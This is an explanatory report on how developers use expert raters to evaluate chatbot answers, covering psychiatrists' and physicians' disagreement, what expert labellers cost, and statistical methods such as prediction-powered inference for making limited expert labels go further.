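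Part of their account is doubtful. They argue that Expert C had a coherent philosophy because Expert C gave the lowest marks for quality and the highest for harm, averaging 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. But they describe 5 as the best score on every factor. If so, Expert C was the most lenient of the three on harm. This reading is also more plausible, since the other would mean that a psychiatrist considered typical answers from leading chatbots close to the worst possible. It also makes Expert C's scores harder to attribute to one philosophy, because Expert C was strict about disclaimers but lenient about harm.

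### What averaging does to such ratings

A developer who needs one label per answer would usually average the three scores. If Expert A scores an answer 4 for boundaries and Expert C scores it 2, their average is 3, a score neither expert gave.

The effect on a trained model depends on how the developer uses the average. Expert C gave 332 answers the same score of 2, which lowers their averages but doesn't change their order. A reward model that learns only which of two answers is better would learn the order of those answers from Experts A and B alone. Expert C's insistence on a reminder could affect only comparisons that involve the other 28 answers, which Expert C scored about 3.6 on average.

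If the developer uses the same averages with a pass mark of 3.5, an answer with scores of 4, 4 and 2 averages 3.3 and fails, so Expert C has something close to a veto. Expert C's influence therefore ranges from almost none to nearly decisive depending on how the developer uses the ratings, and no psychiatrist on the panel proposed either standard. Jafari and colleagues reasonably describe averaging as a policy choice.

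### Whether more training would help

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more practice or discussion would have resolved the disagreement. The psychiatrists had already practised together, and in interviews they seemed to understand the scales but hold different values. Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response," whereas anyone trying to settle the disagreement through discussion assumes that there is a correct answer to find. Longer discussion might also have produced conformity instead of independent judgment.

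The study is too small to support the claim that calibration could not help. With only three psychiatrists, it can't show whether a difference comes from a school of thought or from personal habit. All three trained in the United States, so the study also provides little evidence about how psychiatrists elsewhere would differ. They judged single replies without the patient's history, and scored each reply only once, so the study didn't measure how consistent each psychiatrist's scores would be over time. The researchers acknowledge that further calibration might address some of the differences.

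The dispute about boundaries also looks fairly easy to settle with a written rule. A rubric could state whether an answer must remind the user that it comes from an AI, and Expert A could apply that rule without agreeing with it.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, used a rubric with such a rule, which classes a chatbot's failure to mention that it is an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm. Six clinicians from Spring Health, a mental health company, rated 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk, with three clinicians rating each one. They filled in a form of 30 items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and their answers determined a rating on five dimensions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, compared with 0.147 across all factors for the three psychiatrists.

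Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), who describe the rubric in *VERA-MH*, attribute part of the consistency to asking narrow questions one at a time. But the clinicians also had intensive training, got feedback after every 30 conversations and shared an employer. The conversations also varied more in quality, with 24% of ratings in the most harmful category and 31% in the best, which makes agreement easier to detect. Spring Health paid for the research and employs the researchers, who hold shares in its parent company.

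Even with this training, the clinicians were unanimous on only 75% of ratings. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", because a single item can decide the rating.

Clinicians can therefore agree about suicide risk, at least when someone has already defined a good response. Their agreement shows that they can apply Spring Health's rules consistently, but not whether those rules would keep users safer than Expert C's would.

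### Where physicians disagree in HealthBench

HealthBench provides far more data on disagreement, in the physicians' verdicts that OpenAI used to check its grader. Usually two physicians judged each case, meaning one answer and one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* divides the variation in their verdicts into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Physicians who are stricter or more lenient in general | 2.4% |
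| Criteria that are harder or easier to meet | 15.8% |
| Everything else, which depends on the case | 81.8% |

Differences in how strictly physicians graded overall had little effect on how often they disagreed. When the researchers removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% includes real differences between answers as well as disagreement, because the statistical model has no separate term for the case. For example, one answer may plainly meet a criterion while another plainly fails it. A rough calculation separates the two. If pairs of physicians split on 22.5% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so roughly 62% of the variation comes from physicians giving opposite verdicts on the same case. Subtracting the 2.4% for general strictness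 leaves about 60 of the 81.8 points as disagreement and about 22 as differences between cases.

Rater strictness mattered much more among the three psychiatrists, probably because they rated answers on a five-point scale instead of checking them against a stated criterion. Physicians with different philosophies could also be strict about one criterion and lenient about another, which would leave their overall strictness near average. The data show some sign of this, since the share the researchers attributed to the criterion alone fell by half when they allowed for how each physician treated each criterion.

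Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. They disagreed in 38.5% of cases where fewer than half of the verdicts on an answer's quality were favourable, and in 1.9% where nearly all were. The comparison is partly circular because the researchers used the same verdicts to measure both quality and disagreement. The pattern remained when they left out the case in question, but it explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

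Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled conversations according to whether they were uncertain and why:

| Type of uncertainty | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while real medical ambiguity had no measurable effect (an odds ratio of 1.01, with a plausible range of 0.82 to 1.25). Physicians may easily agree that an answer should admit the evidence is unsettled. But when a man asks about a sore knee without saying what medicines he takes, one physician may picture a healthy runner and another a patient on warfarin. Expert B gave a similar explanation for the psychiatrists' disagreements, saying that each rater had to imagine who was receiving the answer.

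Developers can add such details to a test case, but real users will keep leaving them out. The gain would also be limited, since these labels explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the remaining variation may come from physicians who would have judged the same case differently a second time. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, pathologists who looked again at biopsies with a borderline abnormality repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

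### Noisy verdicts and average improvements

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 handled sensitive conversations better than GPT-4o, based on clinicians' judgments. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% fewer undesirable ones from GPT-5 in conversations about severe mental health symptoms, and 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide.

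The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time, but that doesn't invalidate the comparison. Suppose each response has a correct verdict and clinicians miss it at random, equally often in both directions. Agreement of 74% then means that each clinician is right about 85% of the time. If the true share of undesirable responses fell from 50% to 20%, they would report a fall from 50% to 29%, so random error would make the improvement look smaller than it was. Random error also makes a verdict on any single response unreliable. If the clinicians shared a preference, for example for replies that recommend a hotline, their errors wouldn't cancel out.

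### Questions that experts answer alike

Agreement rises when the question is narrow. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examines which mental health treatments chatbots recommend. Two coders recorded the chatbot's position on each treatment in each response. Alpha was 0.84 when they only had to say whether the chatbot advised against a treatment, and 0.61 when they had to choose among four positions. In an earlier round, most disagreements were about whether the chatbot was recommending a treatment or staying neutral. The researchers amended the coding guide to address this, and agreement was higher in the next round, although the coders were then reading different responses.

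Experts also agree more about what a text contains than about what it implies for a patient. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians scored a tool that tells people how urgently they need care. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave identical scores 90% of the time for medical jargon and 75% for clarity, but 25% for the accuracy of the diagnosis. Still, 88.8% of all their scores were within one point of each other.

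In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters tracked how chatbots responded to a user whose delusions were growing. Their agreement on which stage of recognition a chatbot had reached was 0.82, measured by intraclass correlation. They disagreed about individual days but largely agreed about when a chatbot had changed course, because they could point to the change in the text.

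How much experts agree depends partly on what they are asked. In the study by Philipp and colleagues, the same ten physicians had an alpha of 0.598 on whether an answer was correct but only 0.208 on how difficult the question was. A written reference also helps, as the hospital instructions did in the colonoscopy study. Experts can agree closely even on specialist subjects, as the three safety experts who scored chemical and biological answers for *FUSE* did.

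A developer could raise agreement by asking only questions that experts answer consistently, but might stop measuring what matters most. For example, clinicians can count the technical terms in an answer far more consistently than they can judge whether its diagnosis is right, but the diagnosis matters much more to the patient.

Even substantial agreement can depend on who the raters are. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.64 among three people who rated 50 answers. One was an author of the study, and another agreed with that author so closely that the majority verdict mostly matched the author's. The researchers therefore used the two independent clinicians as the main reference. Automated graders looked more permissive when compared with the stricter of the two.

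### When the model knows more than the rater

Experts can also agree and be wrong, and this becomes more likely as models improve. Virologists wrote and reviewed the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model's developer, gives results for that test and for a similar one about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons. On the second test, 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with a human expert baseline of 31%.

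An expert who gets 31% of such questions right can't mark a model's answers by comparing them with their own. People were still able to write the answer key, because someone who writes a question can choose a subject they know well and have colleagues check the answer, whereas an expert who takes the test has to answer questions about other people's specialities. Experts as a group may therefore set a standard that few of them could meet alone. Setting it this way takes far more work than having an expert read an answer and mark it.

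A weaker expert can still find a stronger model's mistakes. Suppose an expert is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a model is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26% of questions, and the model will be right in about 69% of those disagreements (0.18 out of 0.26), so letting the expert overrule the model would make the results worse. But the expert will disagree with the model on 80% of the questions it gets wrong, so the disagreements are good questions to look up. The benefit shrinks if the expert and the model learned the same mistakes from the same textbooks.

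The expert also has to keep that independent opinion. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw a model's answer to each and decided whether to change their own. Nobody told them whether the model was right. As the title says, their accuracy improved, but they also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. Recording the physician's answer before showing the model's, as the researchers did, at least shows when a physician changes an answer.

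In OpenAI's HealthBench trials, physicians improved older models' answers, but the models of April 2025 outscored the physicians. In 2026, The Decoder reported a similar result on HealthBench Professional, where GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's tool for clinicians scored 59.0 and physicians scored 43.7. About a third of the test came from physicians' deliberate attempts to find weaknesses in models, which should, if anything, have favoured the physicians. But other physicians helped set the standard for scoring the answers, so the result doesn't show that physicians no longer know what a good answer contains.

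A Chinese test gave the opposite result, with physicians scoring higher overall than leading models. In *MedRealMM*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) took 5,620 real consultations from JD Health, an online hospital, including the photographs and laboratory reports that patients had uploaded, and asked 19 models to write the physician's next reply. Leading models met at least as many of the desirable criteria as the physicians, but they made more of the errors that the rubrics penalise.

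This comparison may favour the physicians. A language model drafted each rubric from the reply from the patient's own physician, and some of that reply's choices probably remained after other physicians revised the rubric. Most of the researchers work for JD Health. But the pattern makes sense, because a model that mentions everything relevant will collect points for completeness and have more chances to say something unsafe. Whether models have overtaken physicians depends partly on how heavily the rubric penalises mistakes.

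### Adjudicating, averaging, keeping the spread or measuring outcomes

When raters disagree, developers can have them discuss the case or let another expert decide. This adjudication works best for factual disagreements. If one physician fails an answer because of a drug interaction that the other overlooked, they can check a reference and will probably agree within minutes. Adjudication can also reveal that the raters had imagined different patients. It does much less to resolve a difference in values, where the more senior person may simply prevail. If the raters record their own verdicts first, the developer can at least see what the discussion changed.

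Averaging is more useful for random error. For raters drawn from the same pool, the reliability of an average of k raters is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the ICC for one rater. With the psychiatrists' overall ICC of 0.269, a developer would need nine raters to reach 0.75. For boundaries, it would take 32. A second panel of 32 psychiatrists from the same pool would then produce similar averages. Those averages would still mix several philosophies, in proportions that depend on whom the developer hired.

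Jafari and colleagues would rather keep raters' differing views. They suggest that raters state their clinical approach before they start, and that developers store that approach with each rating. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to raters whose priorities match its own, and a chatbot could respond more cautiously or involve a person on subjects where experts often disagree. This preserves information that averaging would lose, but a chatbot must send one reply, so somebody still has to choose between the approaches. Developers of a general chatbot also can't know in advance whether the next user will be curious or in danger. Some stored disagreements may just be careless clicks, and developers can't tell these from principled objections unless they ask raters for reasons or have them judge some answers twice.

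Outcomes for users would be the best evidence on which approach is right. If users who were reminded that they were talking to an AI were less likely to seek help, Expert C would have a reason to reconsider. Neither the psychiatrists' study nor the one at Spring Health followed any users, because the conversations were invented. The effects may take months or years to appear, and suicide is so rare that a trial would need a very large number of participants. A developer could more realistically measure whether users contacted a hotline or made an appointment. It would need their consent to follow them after the chat, though, and the people in most danger may be the least likely to reply.

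## What expert judgment costs

A developer that needs nine psychiatrists to get one reliable rating has to pay all nine. Many developers find experts through companies that recruit professionals and sell their time by the hour. One of the largest is Mercor, whose clients include OpenAI and Anthropic. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who used to teach at Stanford and now grades chatbots' medical answers through Mercor. She tests models with cases from her own practice, and when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she writes a better one.

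### What raters earn

Simple rating tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average for all AI trainers, including some specialists, at $31 an hour in early 2026. Actual pay can fall well below the advertised rate. The Dagens PS article mentions a company that promised Swedish-speaking labellers at least €26 an hour, but workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

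Physicians earn several times as much. Mercor's *Internal Medicine Expert*, a job listing that includes evaluating model outputs, offers $130 to $180 an hour and is open to doctors in their final year of specialist training. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports up to $250 for a dermatologist, and Ben's Bites, a newsletter summarising a *Financial Times* article, reports up to $375 for a radiologist. One physician quoted by Dagens PS said his hourly rate matched his pay as a doctor, so developers may have to offer roughly what hospitals pay.

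Scientists' pay varies by field. Mercor's *STEM PhDs and Technical Domain Experts* advertises $55 to $80 an hour, although the job description goes up to $90. Biotech scientists who grade models' work have mostly earned $110 to $125 an hour, according to Mercor's *Medical Expert is no longer accepting applications*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, gives $170 an hour for specialists in condensed matter physics.

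Rates for computer security specialists are harder to find. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks job advertisements and gives a median of $90 an hour for red teaming and AI safety roles open to US residents in December 2026. Company medians ranged from $50 to $150. Many kinds of red teaming require no knowledge of computer security, so these figures are only a rough guide. PYMNTS reports up to $120 for software engineers, most of whom aren't security specialists either.

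Experts' pay can depend as much on the recruiting company as on their profession. For medicine and nursing, AITraining.jobs found median pay of $180 at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. The companies may be hiring for different jobs or in different countries, but developers still have no standard price for a medical opinion.

Mercor's average hourly pay also varies by source. *Mercor*, Kim's profile of the company for investors, gives $85 for October 2025. Mercor's website advertises an average of more than $95, while Dagens PS reports $111 from the company's page for experts and about $125 from an interview with its chief executive, Brendan Foody. Pay may have risen, or the mix of work may have changed. The average covers bankers, lawyers and many other professionals as well as scientists and physicians. The calculations below use $95 an hour as a round figure for expert pay and $12 for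 lay pay.

### What the laboratory pays

The laboratory pays more than the rater receives, because the recruiting company takes a share. When Mercor's first client hired a software developer, Mercor passed on about 70% of the fee and kept the rest, according to Fortune (2025).

Mercor doesn't publish its current prices. Kim reports a figure of about 35% from February 2024, but describes it both as a markup on the worker's pay and as Mercor's share of the price. For a worker paid $95 an hour, the laboratory pays $128 an hour if the 35% is a markup, or $146 if it is Mercor's share of the price.

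Mercor's total payments offer a rough check. Dagens PS reports that the company pays out more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that gross revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026 and $3 billion by the end of October. On these figures, workers receive between about half and three quarters of what clients pay, depending on which month the payout figure describes.

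A lawsuit could raise the price further. Kim describes a class action, filed in California in October 2025, that accuses Mercor and OpenAI of wrongly treating employees as independent contractors. If the workers win, Mercor may have to pay for overtime and benefits and would probably pass some of that cost on to its clients.

### The cost of a label

The pay for one label is the hourly rate multiplied by the minutes the label takes, divided by 60. If an answer takes five minutes to judge, a lay label costs $1.00 and an expert label about $7.90. With Mercor's share included, the expert label would cost the laboratory $10.70 to $12.20.

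Averaging several ratings multiplies these costs. Nine expert ratings of one answer cost about $71 before fees. Making the psychiatrists' scores on boundaries reliable would take 32 ratings, or about $253 for one criterion on one answer.

Five minutes is an assumption, and probably too short for much expert work. A physician might need that long just to read a conversation and check one drug interaction. If experts take ten minutes while lay raters take five, an expert label costs almost 16 times as much as a lay label, instead of eight times.

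### The cost of a harm found

A developer looking for dangerous answers cares more about how many it finds than about how many labels it buys. The cost of each harm found is

cost per harm found = cost per label / (share of answers that are harmful × sensitivity)

Suppose that 4% of answers are harmful, and that a lay rater catches 30% of them and an expert 80%. These values are invented. For 1,000 answers, of which 40 are harmful, the results would be:

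| | Lay rater | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for 1,000 labels | $1,000 | $7,917 |
| Harmful answers found | 12 | 32 |
| Harmful answers missed | 28 | 8 |
| **Cost per harm found** | **$83** | **$247** |

The lay rater's cost per harm found is a third of the expert's, but that measure doesn't count the 28 harmful answers the lay rater misses. The expert finds 20 more harms for an extra $6,917, or about $346 each. The expert is therefore the better choice if a missed harm would cost the developer or its users more than $346. A missed harm may well cost more than that if the answer leads someone to take ibuprofen with warfarin, but not if it is merely rude.

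A developer could instead spend the same money on eight lay raters per answer. If their misses were independent, 94% of the harmful answers would be flagged by at least one of them, more than the expert would catch. If half the harms were invisible to every lay rater, as in the earlier example, the eight would catch only about 50%. The better choice therefore depends on how often lay raters miss the same harms, which developers rarely measure.

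False alarms add to the lay rater's cost. If the lay rater also flags 10% of the 960 harmless answers, or 96, and an expert checks every flag at $7.92 each, the checks cost $855. This raises the cost per harm found from $83 to $155, assuming the expert recognises every real harm among the flags. If the lay rater flags 25% of harmless answers, the cost per harm rises to about $250, which eliminates the apparent saving. Experts raise false alarms too, so a full comparison would also add to their cost. A developer that doesn't check the flags saves this money but may train its model to refuse harmless questions.

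The cost per harm found also rises sharply as harms become rarer. At the 0.01% rate that OpenAI estimated for possible emergencies involving psychosis or mania, an expert who reads messages at random and catches 80% of cases would cost about $99,000 per case found. Even at $12 an hour, a lay rater who catches 30% would cost about $33,000 per case.

### Thousands of ratings for one model

Gupta and colleagues' study of attack plans shows how much expert work a single assessment can require. Its group sizes imply about 709 plans, including those revised on the second day. At least four experts rated each plan, which makes at least 2,836 ratings. If every plan had needed the two extra adjudicators, the total would have been 4,254.

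Each of these ratings took much more work than a label such as "harmful". A technical expert gave three scores for every stage of a plan and two for the whole plan, so a five-stage plan required 17 scores. The researchers do not report what they paid the experts or how long a rating took. If each rating took an hour at $95, the minimum of 2,836 ratings would cost about $270,000 before any agency fee, for one test of one model. Amazon had to run a follow-up test after it added safeguards.

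Gupta and colleagues told the experts that their scores should reflect a plan's errors, but that they didn't need to record which steps were wrong or why. This may have saved some time, though a developer who later doubts a low score has to pay someone to read the plan again.

Smaller developers may manage with far less expert input. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial in which 20 novices wrote protocols for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a bioweapon, with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Two outside specialists helped write the rubric, and one expert scored each final protocol. The developer acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant. With only one scorer, it also could not measure whether another expert would have agreed.

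### Costs other than pay

Recruitment and vetting are the best documented of these costs. According to Kim, Mercor has an AI interview each applicant by video for 20 minutes, then checks the identity and background of those it selects. Mercor had evaluated more than 468,000 applicants by February 2025 and had about 30,000 active experts that October. It reuses assessments for similar projects, so a physician doesn't have to qualify again for each one.

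Recruiting for hazardous subjects takes more manual work. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to write attack plans. More than 2,000 registered, and staff vetted each of them, which left 527 usable participants. These were all non-specialists, and the researchers also had to recruit the experts.

Developers also have to check that experts do the work themselves. Mint reports that Mercor's contractors must install software that tracks their time, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI. A company spokeswoman said that some had been caught doing so. When this happens, a developer could pay $95 an hour for labels that a chatbot produced, and those labels would miss the same problems the chatbot misses.

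Foody says that demand for experts is three to four times what Mercor can supply, according to Dagens PS. He was talking about experts of all kinds, and he has an interest in describing them as scarce because he sells their time. The Amazon study offers better evidence about weapons experts. Gupta and colleagues list 11 technical experts for radiological plans and 11 for nuclear plans, but say that these were largely the same people. Their total of 67 experts is consistent with the two groups being identical. If they were, 11 people provided at least 686 technical ratings, or about 62 each. A misconception shared among so few people could affect the results for two of the four kinds of weapon.

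Time limits make expert work cheaper but probably less accurate. Wen and colleagues tested only a three-minute limit, so nobody knows how many more errors their readers would have found in ten minutes. A developer that sets a limit therefore has to guess how much accuracy it will lose.

Confidentiality is a well-documented commercial practice. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* describes strict non-disclosure agreements for Mercor's contractors. Such agreements can stop a rater from asking an outside colleague about a difficult case, but dangerous biological information would need much stronger protection. Anthropic recommends strong security and trusted partners for work of that kind, but does not say what they cost. The expense is plausible, since a developer may need secure computers and may have to turn away qualified people who can't pass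 a background check, but claims about its size are so far unsupported.

Conflicts of interest are easier to document than their effects. Some of the researchers who tested Amazon's model worked for Amazon, and others worked for the consultancy Nemesys. The experts didn't know which plans had involved the model, which protects the comparison between plans, but this blinding doesn't protect the choice of thresholds, which the researchers set partly in discussion with the experts. An outside panel might have chosen stricter or more lenient thresholds. Such a panel would add to the cost, and the developer would still have to give it access to an unreleased model.

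Experts who depend on income from rating may also hesitate to criticise a client's project. One anonymous Mercor contractor told Advisor Perspectives that they would never again earn as much as they do now. This is a reason to keep the job, but it is not evidence that anyone softens their ratings to keep it.

The least well documented burden is the strain of reading harmful content. Raters may spend hours on conversations about suicide or plans for mass killing, and this probably affects some of them. Gupta and colleagues do not report whether their experts found the work distressing, and Mercor's published rates show no separate allowance for it. Developers could record how many raters leave such projects early and how much counselling or shorter shifts cost. A budget that counts only hourly pay will probably be too low for the most disturbing subjects.

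## How to make limited expert judgment go further

A developer with tens of thousands of answers to judge may be able to pay for only a few hundred expert labels. It can have experts judge the hardest answers, use their labels to correct an automated grader's scores, or rely mainly on cheaper raters assisted by a model.

### Sending experts the cases that divide models

In the simplest version, several language models label every answer, and the developer accepts the label if they agree and asks an expert if they don't. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* measures disagreement on a yes-or-no label as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. The result is 0 when all the models agree, 0.14 when one of 13 differs from the rest, and 0.5 when they split evenly.

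The researchers checked whether the texts this measure identifies as hard are also hard for experts. They took two earlier political science studies, one of climate speeches at the United Nations and one of World Bank loan conditions. From each, they picked the ten texts on which 13 models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Five political scientists who worked on these subjects then labelled the texts independently, two for the speeches and three for the loan conditions.

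| Agreement | Texts on which models agreed | Texts on which models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 93% | 60% |
| Experts with models | 90% | 56% |
| Models with each other | 99% | 57% |

Each text had only two possible labels, so 60% agreement is not far above the 50% that coin tosses would produce. The models' disagreement did point to hard cases, but these 40 texts were the extremes, and the contrast would be smaller on an ordinary mix of texts.

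The method therefore gives experts the cases on which they are least reliable. Suppose every case has a correct label and experts miss it at random. Agreement of 93% then means each expert is right about 96% of the time, while agreement of 60% means only 72%. On the hard cases, a majority of three experts would be right about 81% of the time and a majority of five about 87%. The developer sends fewer cases to experts but needs more experts for each one. Some of these cases may have no single correct label, and extra experts would then only show how much opinions differ.

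*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), which tests models on sorting patients' messages by urgency, warns that clinicians may be less consistent on the cases that models pass to them. Not every project accounts for this inconsistency. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians reviewed 50 of the items where a benchmark's original answer differed most from a recomputed one. Only one physician reviewed each item, so the study couldn't show how often a second would have disagreed.

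A developer can also use a model's confidence to decide which cases to send to human raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a model at Google DeepMind that searched the web to check facts in 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. They ran the model 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave this verdict. They sent the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less to raters recruited through Prolific.

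These raters were not experts, but on those 280 sentences their majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model. Combining the two raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

### Errors on which the models agree

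Reviewers can correct only the answers that the developer sends them. Based on the figures that Jain and colleagues report, the model was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and only 111 of these were among the 280 sent to raters. The model was confident about the other 125, so even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often a model's unanimous answers to medical exam questions were wrong. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered each question eight times. On one test, all eight answers matched in the first round for 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. These rates are probably higher than a developer would see with a varied panel of current models, because eight answers from one small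 model are less independent than answers from eight different models.

The researchers then tried to tell the wrong unanimous answers from the right ones by having the system search for evidence against its own answer and answer again. It abandoned wrong answers 14.0 to 26.5% of the time and correct ones 3.3 to 5.5% of the time. They combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another. The system could then accept about 55% of the unanimous answers with an error rate of 9.0%.

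Applied to all 746 answers, this rule would accept about 413, including 37 wrong ones, and leave 333 for physicians to read. Those 333 would include about 63 errors, compared with 45 in a random sample of the same size. The rule uses physicians' time better than random sampling, but it would still accept more than a third of the errors.

Researchers disagree about how much using models from different companies makes their errors less alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, which is a reason to mix developers. It also reports that more accurate models share more errors, so the benefit may shrink as models improve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that model judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either.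 In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the specialised decision models tested.

A developer can find some of these errors by having experts check a random sample of the answers on which the models agree. If the experts check 300 answers and find no mistakes, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest are wrong, assuming that experts would recognise a mistake. Some labels are too important to check only by sampling. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* recommends that people review every message that models label urgent, whether or not the models agree. This review catches false alarms but can still miss an urgent message that every model labels routine.

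### Correcting many grades with a few expert labels

Developers often need to know how common harmful answers are without having to identify each one. For this purpose, they can use a method called prediction-powered inference. An automated grader marks every answer as harmful (1) or harmless (0), and experts label a small random sample. The developer then calculates

estimate = mean grade on all answers + mean of (expert label − grade) on the expert-labelled answers

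Suppose the grader marks 12% of all answers as harmful. In the expert-labelled sample, it also marks 12%, while the experts mark 9%. The correction is −3 percentage points, so the estimate for the whole set is 9%.

The correction is essential. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, tested it on several real datasets, and in every one the range calculated from uncorrected predictions did not include the true value.

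How much the grades help depends on how closely they follow the experts' labels. With N grades and n expert labels, the variance of the estimate is roughly

variance ≈ Var(grade)/N + Var(expert label − grade)/n

The first term is small because grades are cheap, so N can be very large. The second is small if the grader usually agrees with the experts.

In an invented example, a grader produces 20,000 grades, experts provide 200 labels, and 10% of answers are harmful. The grader disagrees with the experts on 5% of answers. Half of these disagreements are missed harms and half are false alarms, so the errors cancel out on average. At these rates, the grader catches 75% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2.8% of harmless ones.

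With expert labels alone, the variance is 0.10 × 0.90 / 200, or 0.00045. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error, which here is 2.1 percentage points. With the grades, the variance is 0.09/20,000 + 0.05/200, or about 0.00025, and the standard error falls to 1.6 points. Without the grades, experts would have to label about 354 answers to reach the same standard error.

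### When harm is rare

If only 1% of answers are harmful, and the grader still catches 75% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2.8% of harmless ones, its errors no longer cancel out. Harmless answers far outnumber harmful ones, so the grader wrongly flags many more answers than it misses. A developer who trusted these 20,000 grades would report that 3.5% of answers were harmful instead of 1%, with a standard error of only about 0.13 points.

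The correction removes this bias but adds a lot of random error. A sample of 200 answers will contain about two harmful ones, so the expert labels hardly vary. It will also contain five or six false alarms by the grader, and that number varies more. If one sample contains three false alarms and another contains eight, their corrections differ by 2.5 points, which is more than the harm rate the developer is trying to measure. The standard error rises from 0.70 points with expert labels alone to 1.2 points when the grades are added. The developer could get the same accuracy from a third of the expert labels without using the grader.

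Giving the grades less weight solves this problem:

estimate = λ × mean grade on all answers + mean of (expert label − λ × grade) on the expert-labelled answers

A weight λ of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the grader out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays correct on average for any fixed weight, even if the grader is biased. The best weight is roughly the covariance between grades and expert labels divided by the variance of the grades. It is about 0.72 when 10% of answers are harmful and 0.21 when 1% are.

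| Standard error, in percentage points | 10% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 200 expert labels alone | 2.1 | 0.70 |
| With 20,000 unweighted grades | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| With 20,000 weighted grades | 1.5 | 0.65 |

The weighted grades are worth only about 36 extra expert labels when the harm rate is 1%, but more than 200 when it is 10%.

The table assumes that the developer knows the best weight, but in practice the developer has to estimate it from the same few expert labels. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, describes a way to choose the weight automatically and calls it "essentially never worse" than using either expert labels alone or the original method. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this is not guaranteed for small samples. For normally distributed data, the grades help only if their correlation with the expert labels is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is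 the number of expert labels. That minimum is 0.07 for 200 labels and 0.24 for 20.

The grader in the example has a correlation of about 0.39 at the 1% harm rate, so it would pass this test even with 20 labels. But yes-or-no labels with so few harms are far from normally distributed. About 13% of random samples of 200 would contain no harmful answers, and such a sample can't show whether the grader recognises harm.

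*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for working out in advance how many labels a developer needs, and warns that developers who treat grades as expert labels will plan for too few. In the example with 10% harmful answers, reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take 900 expert labels alone, or about 440 expert labels combined with weighted grades.

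### Choosing which answers to label

The sample that experts judge has to be random, but answers can have different chances of selection. In the second example, the grader flags 700 of the 20,000 answers, and 150 of those are harmful. It passes the other 19,300, of which 50 are harmful. A simple random sample of 200 would include only about seven flagged answers, even though most of the harmful answers are flagged.

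Suppose experts instead label 45 flagged answers and 155 unflagged ones, each chosen at random within its group. The developer estimates the harm rate in each group and combines the two according to their sizes:

estimate = 0.035 × harmful share of flagged answers + 0.965 × harmful share of unflagged answers

The standard error falls to about 0.45 points. Experts would have to label roughly 490 answers to match that if every answer were equally likely to be chosen. In this case, choosing the answers well saves far more expert time than weighting the grades does.

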